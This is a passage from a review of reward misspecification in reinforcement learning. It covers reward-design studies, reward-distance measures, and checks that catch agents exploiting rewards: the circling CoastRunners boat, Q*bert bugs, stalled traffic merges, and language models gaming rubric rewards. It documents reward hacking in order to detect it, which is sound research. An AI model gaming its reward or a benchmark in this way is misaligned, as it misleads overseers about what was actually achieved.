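This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the reward favours driving if the car covers more than 55 kilometres per crash. Even the most cautious of the nine published rewards favoured driving at a crash rate 2,000 times the estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

One defence of these rewards is that an agent with a heavy crash penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but suggest starting with a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves. The comparison is also unfair to one of the nine papers, which used a racing video game. For the other eight, the result means only that the reward would have favoured driving even if the trained cars had crashed this often, not that they did.

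The same comparison works for standard benchmarks. In Humanoid, for instance, it exposes the high reward for standing still.

### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues suspect they found no drastic loopholes because designers had already noticed them during trial and error and adjusted the reward. That is an advantage of trial and error, but it also has drawbacks. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

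Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can't eat while it is thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

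When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards (83%) had the intended best policy. Only 14 (47%) still did when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 16 participants (53%) had failed to specify the task. Most of them had made the mistake of rating how good each state was without adding up the rewards over an episode. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the states looks sensible. Comparing the total reward for that behaviour with the total for a trip to the food would have exposed the mistake.

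Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards with the same algorithm at two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8. A reward's ranking at one discount factor barely predicted its ranking at the other (the correlation was 0.07). One reward, tested 30 times with each of two algorithms, averaged about 139,000 non-hungry steps over training with DDQN (a variant of DQN) and about 15,000 with A2C.

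A reward tuned with one algorithm is a problem for benchmarks because it gives that algorithm an advantage over the others. However, the evidence comes from a single toy task, and nobody has measured the advantage in Atari or MuJoCo.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

If designers already have a reward they trust, they can measure how far a new one is from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC that doesn't require training an agent. It works in two steps:

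1. It converts both rewards to a standard form, which removes any potential-based shaping.
2. It computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two rewards that differ only in scale and potential-based shaping have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, as long as the sample covers the moves the agent will make.

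EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't show up in a trained agent's behaviour. In one small grid world, two rewards had the same best policy as long as every move succeeded, so agents trained on either would have behaved identically. But the EPIC distance between the rewards was 0.27, because one of them had a much larger penalty for falling off a cliff. If the agent sometimes slipped, the best policy under that reward was to take a detour around the cliff.

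The measure's result depends heavily on which moves are sampled. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to produce a misleading result. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot in a maze, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from correct examples. A higher true return is better, and an agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19.

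| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the first two samples, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, yet the agent trained on Mirage did far worse. Those samples were misleading because random play rarely reached the spot and the expert had no reason to go there. The mixture revealed the problem, but a designer who doesn't know where such a spot is can't be sure that any sample includes it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) reports that EPIC can also be inaccurate for rewards learned from data, because it tests them on moves unlike those in their training data.

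*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of measures that also account for how the environment responds to actions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

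Estimates are less precise in larger tasks. In Reacher, a MuJoCo task in which an arm reaches for a target, the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for a reward that was the exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates still put the four test rewards in the expected order, so designers can use them to compare candidates, but a single estimate means little on its own.

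Both measures need a trusted reward function to compare against. CoastRunners had no such function for good racing. If it had, OpenAI could have trained the agent on that instead.

### Comparing a reward with human judgement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, avoid the need for a trusted reward by asking a person to rank examples of behaviour. Their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking agrees with the person's. If there are no ties, it is

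coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The measure ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The driving example uses the same payoffs as the risk calculation above and adds a risky driver who succeeds in 90% of trips and crashes in the rest.

| Behaviour | Average return | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
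| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The measure's weakness is that it counts every pair equally. The one disagreement, over whether a car should drive with a 10% chance of crashing, matters more than the other five pairs put together, so designers should look at the individual disagreements as well as the coefficient.

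In a study with 11 practitioners, the coefficient helped people choose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. Adding a chart of the disagreements raised this to 95%. However, the researchers generated the study's "human" ranking from the task's true measure of success.

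Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test in which 11 practitioners chose all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had judged pairs of video clips by hand. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the alignment coefficient, and in 20% if not. This is weak evidence, because one group had only six people and the other five. The 20% and its standard error are consistent with one person's reward working almost every time and the other four people's never working. The coefficient saved little effort, since designers who used it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

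### Rewards that fail only with stronger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the same faulty reward affects weaker and stronger agents. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game River Raid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured each agent's true return.

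| Task | Fault in the reward | Did larger networks have a lower true return? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| COVID | Health costs given too little weight | No |
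| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| River Raid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes, without a sudden drop |

In one of the traffic tasks, a controlled car had to join a busy motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. For example, if all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 20. If the controlled car stays stopped and the other 19 travel at 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though one commuter never arrives.

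With the River Raid reward that undervalued smooth movement, longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such drop. Finer control of the cars and more COVID testing also tended to lower the true return.

A designer who tested the faulty reward on a small or barely trained network would have missed most of these failures, because the faulty and true returns would have risen together. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards early in training and again when the agent scored highest on the faulty reward. The correlation was positive in most cases and tended to be higher early on.

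A reward function that passes a test with today's agents may fail with better ones. In one standard benchmark, the simulated cheetah started cartwheeling only after researchers had tuned the learning method unusually well. Checks on paper avoid this problem because a designer can calculate the reward for blocking a slip road or circling even if no agent has learned to do either.

The researchers made all nine rewards faulty on purpose, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often reward functions fail in general. Some of the failures are also debatable. Many patients would prefer the treatment chosen by the larger insulin networks, which reduced the patient's health risk. Those networks count as failures only because the true reward in that task was the cost of treatment.

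### Faults outside the reward

Some of the River Raid agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on. They were rewarded for surviving without shooting, so they scored well by doing nothing. Nobody could have found this bug, the Q*bert bug or the sliding along walls in Habitat by studying the reward. A simulator bug lets agents do things that the designer doesn't know are possible, so the designer has no reason to calculate the reward for doing them.

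The code may also compute a different reward from the one in the documentation. In version 4 of Humanoid, for example, the contact penalty was always zero, which you could not tell from reading the formula. Running a scripted fall and comparing the reward at each step with a hand calculation would have revealed the error, and this takes no training either.

Checking the reward function can't reveal the shortcuts an agent might learn, because the reward is correct. The fault in CoinRun was that the coin was always in the same place, and in StarCraft it was that the battles hardly varied. To find these faults before training, designers would have to examine how much the levels or battles vary.

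A sound reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the best policy. In Bank Heist, the reward would have passed the loop check because playing the game properly scores far more than collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but the agents still got stuck in that loop.

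## Which checks on a trained agent would have caught the known cases?

Watching episodes, running a trivial baseline and testing the agent in a modified environment would together probably have caught all eleven cases in the table below, but no single check would have caught them all. Watching episodes, for instance, reveals that a boat is going in circles but not that an agent has memorised a battle.

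In the table, "found" marks the check that revealed the fault, or the one the published account mainly relies on. "Missed" marks a check that researchers had in place but that didn't reveal the fault. "Likely" is a judgement that the check would have worked for someone who didn't already know what was wrong, and a dash means it probably wouldn't have.

| Case | Watching episodes | Trivial baseline | Independent success measure | Modified environment | Second simulator or robot | Inspecting the network |
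|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, circling for targets | found | – | likely | – | – | – |
| Q*bert, million-point bug | found | – | likely | – | unclear | – |
| Half Cheetah, cartwheeling | found | – | likely | – | unclear | – |
| StarCraft, leaving the battlefield | found | – | missed | – | – | – |
| NetHack, staying near the surface | likely | – | found | – | – | – |
| Atari pinball, nudging the table | likely | – | – | – | – | found |
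| StarCraft, winning without seeing the enemy | – | found | – | likely | – | – |
| Offline Hopper, hopping without rewards | – | found | – | – | – | – |
| CoinRun, running past the coin | – | – | – | found | – | missed |
| Pong, following the opponent's paddle | – | – | – | found | – | missed |
| Habitat, sliding along walls | unclear | – | – | likely | found | – |

Researchers found four of the eleven faults by watching the agent, more than by any other check, but they probably also use this check more than the others. The table may overstate how well the checks work, because it contains only faults that somebody found.

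### How many episodes are enough?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues discovered both Q*bert exploits by watching their agents play. They could easily have missed the million-point bug, which appeared in only 8 of the network's 30 test episodes. At that rate, the chance that n episodes all look normal is (22/30)ⁿ.

Testing an agent for n episodes without seeing an exploit only puts an upper bound on how often the exploit occurs. If it occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance of never seeing it in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

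| Episodes watched | Chance of missing the Q*bert bug | Upper bound on the exploit's rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 21% | 45% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 3% |

The 3/n rule gives too high a bound for small samples, such as 60% instead of 45% for five episodes. It is still accurate enough for planning, and it implies that a researcher needs about 300 clean episodes to lower the bound to 1%.

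These figures assume that the episodes differ, which is often untrue in Atari games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list 12 average scores for Q*bert from their own experiments, each over 30 episodes that began with a random number of idle steps. Nine of the 12 have a standard deviation of zero, so the network scored the same in every episode. Thirty such episodes may provide little more evidence than one. The bound also applies only to the network in the recordings. Only one of the three networks trained with the same settings found the bug, so a few episodes from every network are more useful than many from one.

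Researchers can do much better by using scores to choose which episodes to watch. If they run 30 episodes and watch only the one with the highest score, they will miss the Q*bert bug only if none of the 30 triggers it, which has a probability of about 0.01%. The published standard deviation was larger than the average score, which was already a warning that a few episodes were very unlike the rest. Watching the highest-scoring episode works only for exploits that raise the score.

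A viewer can also see a fault without recognising it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. Non-experts identified the flaw 57% of the time at first, and 90% after seeing altered game states that would have changed the agent's choice.

Recordings are worth keeping even if nobody watches them at the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, recommends auditing behaviour separately from both the reward and the accuracy score. When a model games its reward, the reward goes up, so researchers can't rely on it to detect the problem. Stored episodes also let researchers ask new questions about old runs.

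### Checks that do not rely on a viewer

A trivial baseline takes little work because it needs to run only once per benchmark, not once per paper. But it exposes a flaw only if it lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The StarCraft designers tried a baseline without tactics, and its failure reassured them. A later baseline that could not see the enemy exposed the problem. The offline robots in the table also count as this kind of baseline, since they were trained without the correct reward.

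An independent measure of success is easy to add if the simulator already records the relevant facts. Counting finished races would have caught the CoastRunners boat, and measuring the share of time the cheetah's body was upright would have caught the cartwheel. Atari games are harder to check because the contents of the console's memory are unlabeled. Delfosse and colleagues removed much of this difficulty in JAXtari, whose rewritten games make every object's position directly available to other programs.

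The measure itself can be wrong. StarCraft's win rate counted battles that the built-in AI had won, and in NetHack a hallucinating character was credited with reaching the Oracle although it never left the first level. In both cases the software recorded the outcome but not how it came about. Checking a second fact about the same episode, such as the units' positions in StarCraft or the dungeon level in NetHack, would have revealed the error.

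Testing agents in modified environments exposed the shortcuts they had learned in CoinRun and Pong, where ordinary play looked faultless. These tests are the easiest of the checks to misread, because an agent can also fail simply because the game looks unfamiliar. Researchers should therefore record what the agent does as well as its score.

### A second simulator

The most direct way to check a claim about robots is to test the agent on a real one, but this is much slower than testing in simulation. For games, the nearest equivalent is to test the agent on a second version of the software.

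Delfosse and colleagues had to make sure that their rewritten Atari games matched the originals, and they used a procedure with four stages:

1. A language model reads the official documentation and the original game manuals and writes a specification. It lists the actions, the rules of movement and collision, and every way to score points or end the game.
2. Another language-model agent compares the code with the specification in both directions. It looks for rules that the code leaves out and for code that no rule explains.
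3. People check the matched code. For anything unexplained, they play the original game and the new version side by side.
4. Standard agents train on both versions with the same settings, and the researchers compare the learning curves and look for unintended shortcuts.

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo from 15 blocks by jumping on ice floes. Pressing the fire button reverses a row of floes and removes one block. The second stage revealed code that let the player reverse floes without losing a block once the igloo was complete, a rule that wasn't in the specification. A person then played the original game and found that it behaved the same way.

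This procedure checks whether a copy is faithful, not whether the game is a good test. A faithful copy also has the original's loopholes, and Delfosse and colleagues report that agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist. A rewritten game might lack the Q*bert bug, because no manual describes it. But if the trained network's score collapsed in the new version, that would not prove that the original score came from the bug, because trivial differences between simulators often make agents fail.

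Building a second version of an emulator can still reveal faults in the first. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console in two programming languages and compared both versions with the emulator that DeepMind had used. Both matched it in memory and on screen in all 64 games tested. The researchers also found that DeepMind's emulator filled some cartridge memory according to the time of day instead of its random seed, so one game's demonstration looked different on every run. They detected this by comparing screens, since comparing the console's main memory didn't reveal it.

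The work took about 137 hours over 29 days, and coding agents wrote much of the software. That much time is too much for a single paper on a learning algorithm, but modest for a benchmark that hundreds of papers use.

### Do saliency maps explain behaviour?

A saliency map colours the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice of action. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced a method for making these maps for game-playing agents, and presented them as a way to tell whether an agent decides for the right or wrong reasons. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), saliency maps helped reveal the pinball exploit, in which the agent scored entirely by nudging the table and never used the flippers. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few such nudges.

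*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims between them. Forty of the claims (87%) offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with any further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such explanations by changing the game instead of the picture. One was the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at the tunnel in the wall of bricks. The map was bright around the tunnel, but the bright area didn't reliably follow the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene, as it should have if the idea was right. The agent seemed to respond to a place on the screen rather than to tunnels in general.

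The other two explanations came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the saliency map, as expected if the agent was avoiding them, but Atrey and colleagues found no meaningful link between brightness and distance. The displayed score was also bright, although a player doesn't need to look at it. When they reset the displayed number, fixed it, randomised it or made it count down, the agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early. The saliency map hardly changed, and correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

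In Amidar, the saliency map correctly highlighted the score, a number that should have been irrelevant but that the agent's play depended on. The map couldn't show how the agent used the score or how badly it would play without it. Maps seem most useful when a shortcut relies on something that a good player would ignore. In Pong, a good player might also watch the opponent's paddle, so a map that highlights it looks normal.

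Even a correct calculation can produce a misleading map. In Space Invaders, the cannon's position is a whole number, so an infinitely small push on the joystick doesn't move the cannon. The standard calculation measures the effect of infinitely small changes, so, as Maier and colleagues showed, it gives the joystick's effect on the screen as zero. They could recognise the error only because they knew exactly how the console works, and nobody knows a trained network that well.

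Newer research has tried to make the maps less subjective. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how the maps change during training and counts only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically and quantitatively. One of those found that PPO agents' maps came to resemble the gaze of human players as the agents improved. This resemblance tells us something about learning, but it is weak evidence of skill for the same reason as in Pong.

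### Looking inside a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the game CoinRun for about two billion steps, until it failed only one level in 200. They then built a tool to show which objects on the screen raise or lower the network's estimate of its chance of success. Coins raised the estimate and obstacles lowered it, as they should. But at one moment the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

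They tested their explanation by editing the network. If they had correctly identified the part that detects buzzsaws, weakening it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change nothing else. The table shows the share of levels the agent failed because of each obstacle, out of 10,000 levels per network.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
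| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits targeted the right features but did not fully blind the network to buzzsaws. An agent that couldn't see buzzsaws at all failed 32% of levels because of them, more than the edited network did, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

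The inspection by Hilton and colleagues was far more careful than most, but it missed the agent's main shortcut. Langosco and colleagues later ran the same published network on levels where the coin had been moved, and it continued to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin. These levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may have confused the network a little, but it still crossed them competently. In the levels Hilton and colleagues studied, the coin always marked the end, so a network that valued the coin would have looked much the same as one that valued the end of the level. Inspection explains how a network responds to the situations it is shown, but only changing the situation can separate two cues that always appear together.

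Inspection also worked worst on agents that had memorised their levels. Two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense to them. The average was 84% for networks trained on 100,000 levels and 20% for those trained on only 100. The judgements were subjective. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. Testing these agents on new levels is a simpler way to expose them. They completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62–64% of new ones.

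Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, on a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner. The researchers could tell from the tree alone that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. They confirmed this by moving the goal and the surrounding lava, which left the agent stuck. Retraining with varied positions fixed the problem. The grid world is tiny, though, and a tree for an Atari game would first need software to turn the picture into a list of objects.

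Nobody yet knows which of these methods is best at finding faults. Rachum and colleagues propose a direct comparison, in which a coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair it. Its score would be

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is an agent's performance on the task. A method gets credit only for improving on the repairs that the coding agent makes without it. The proposal has no results yet, but Rachum and colleagues predict that some methods will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They also cite research on language models in which most methods that look inside the model did no better than asking it questions for the same budget.

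### Automatic detection of odd policies

Pan and colleagues tested whether software could flag a badly behaved policy when nobody can measure its true reward. Their detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one that people have judged acceptable. At each step, it measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, using either the Jensen-Shannon or the Hellinger distance. It treats the unknown policy as suspicious if the average or range of these distances over an episode is large.

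The table shows how often each detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, across all possible pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the junction | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
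| Merging traffic, speed in place of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID rules, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The figures are also imprecise because the samples are small. The COVID task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs, so a score of 45.2% means 19 pairs were in the right order and 88.1% means 37 were. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers left out every policy that was hard to classify.

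A more basic problem is that distance from a trusted policy measures how unusual behavior is, not whether it is wrong. A detector that compares moves with those of ordinary Go players would flag AlphaGo's move 37. Detectors like this may also miss an agent that has learned a shortcut, because on ordinary levels it acts much like a skilled agent. They are better suited to choosing which episodes a person should watch.

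Software can also help find when in training an exploit began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automated auditor on language models whose answers were rewarded according to written criteria. In three successful cases, the auditor measured a suspected shortcut in versions of the model saved throughout training, found the period when it became common, and examined that period closely. In a fourth case, it compared only the first and last versions, which can reveal a shortcut but not when it started. The paper requires three pieces of evidence: an early version without the shortcut, a period of sharp increase, and later versions that still earn reward for it.

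### Searching for exploits on purpose

Benchmark designers can look for loopholes before release instead of waiting for an ordinary agent to find them. BenchJack does this for language-model benchmarks. Some algorithms, such as Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge and the evolution strategy in Q*bert, already do something similar in games without anyone intending it.

Searches for exploits through repeated training runs take a lot of computing time and can't prove that a game is free of them. Each training run by Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 400 processors for ten hours, or 4,000 processor-hours. If one run in three finds the million-point bug, a designer would need eight runs on that one game, or 32,000 processor-hours, to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

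Asking or paying experienced players may be cheaper. People already knew about the treasure room curse and the lower-scoring of the two Q*bert exploits. But players are less likely to know about faults that take inhuman timing to trigger, and they can't help with shortcuts, which depend on what a particular network has learned.

### What a paper could report

Guidelines for the standard suites mostly make scores comparable. None of SABER's rules for Atari games requires evidence that the agent played as intended. JAXtari's scripts record the random seed, episode length, software version and hardware, which would help another team reproduce a score whether or not it came from an exploit.

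JAXtari's robustness protocol goes further. For each game and modification, Delfosse and colleagues ask for the agent's score in the original game, its score in the modified game and the relative change. Zhu and colleagues ask even more directly whether an agent needs the tested ability to succeed, but their checklist is for people who build benchmarks for language-model agents, not for those who report scores on Atari or MuJoCo.

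A short minimum report on a trained agent could contain:

- The ability that the score is supposed to show.
- The score of every test episode for every trained network, with recordings of the highest, the lowest and a middle one.
- One measure of the intended task that is not part of the reward, such as races finished or time spent upright.
- The score of a baseline that lacks the claimed ability.
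- The agent's score in at least one modified environment, chosen before the results are known, and the score of random play in both versions.

Computing time is a weak reason to skip these checks, since JAXtari's tests on modified games needed only about 1% as much as the main training runs. Benchmark maintainers could run the baselines once and publish them for everyone. They could also choose the modifications, so that researchers wouldn't be tempted to pick easy ones.

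The objection is stronger for human time. At three recordings per network, a study of 15 games with three networks each would produce 135 recordings. If each lasts five minutes, they take about 11 hours to watch, or under three at four times normal speed. A study of 57 games with five networks each would produce 855 recordings, which would take more than 400 hours at 30 minutes each. Nobody will watch all of those, but the researchers could publish them all and watch only the highest-scoring episode of each network in the ten games that contribute most to their claimed improvement. That makes 50 recordings, which take a little over six hours to watch at four times normal speed.

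A paper that claims only that one algorithm scores higher than another doesn't need a modified environment or a baseline without the skill. It still needs the individual scores and the recordings, because a single run in which the simulated cheetah cartwheels can determine which algorithm has the higher average.
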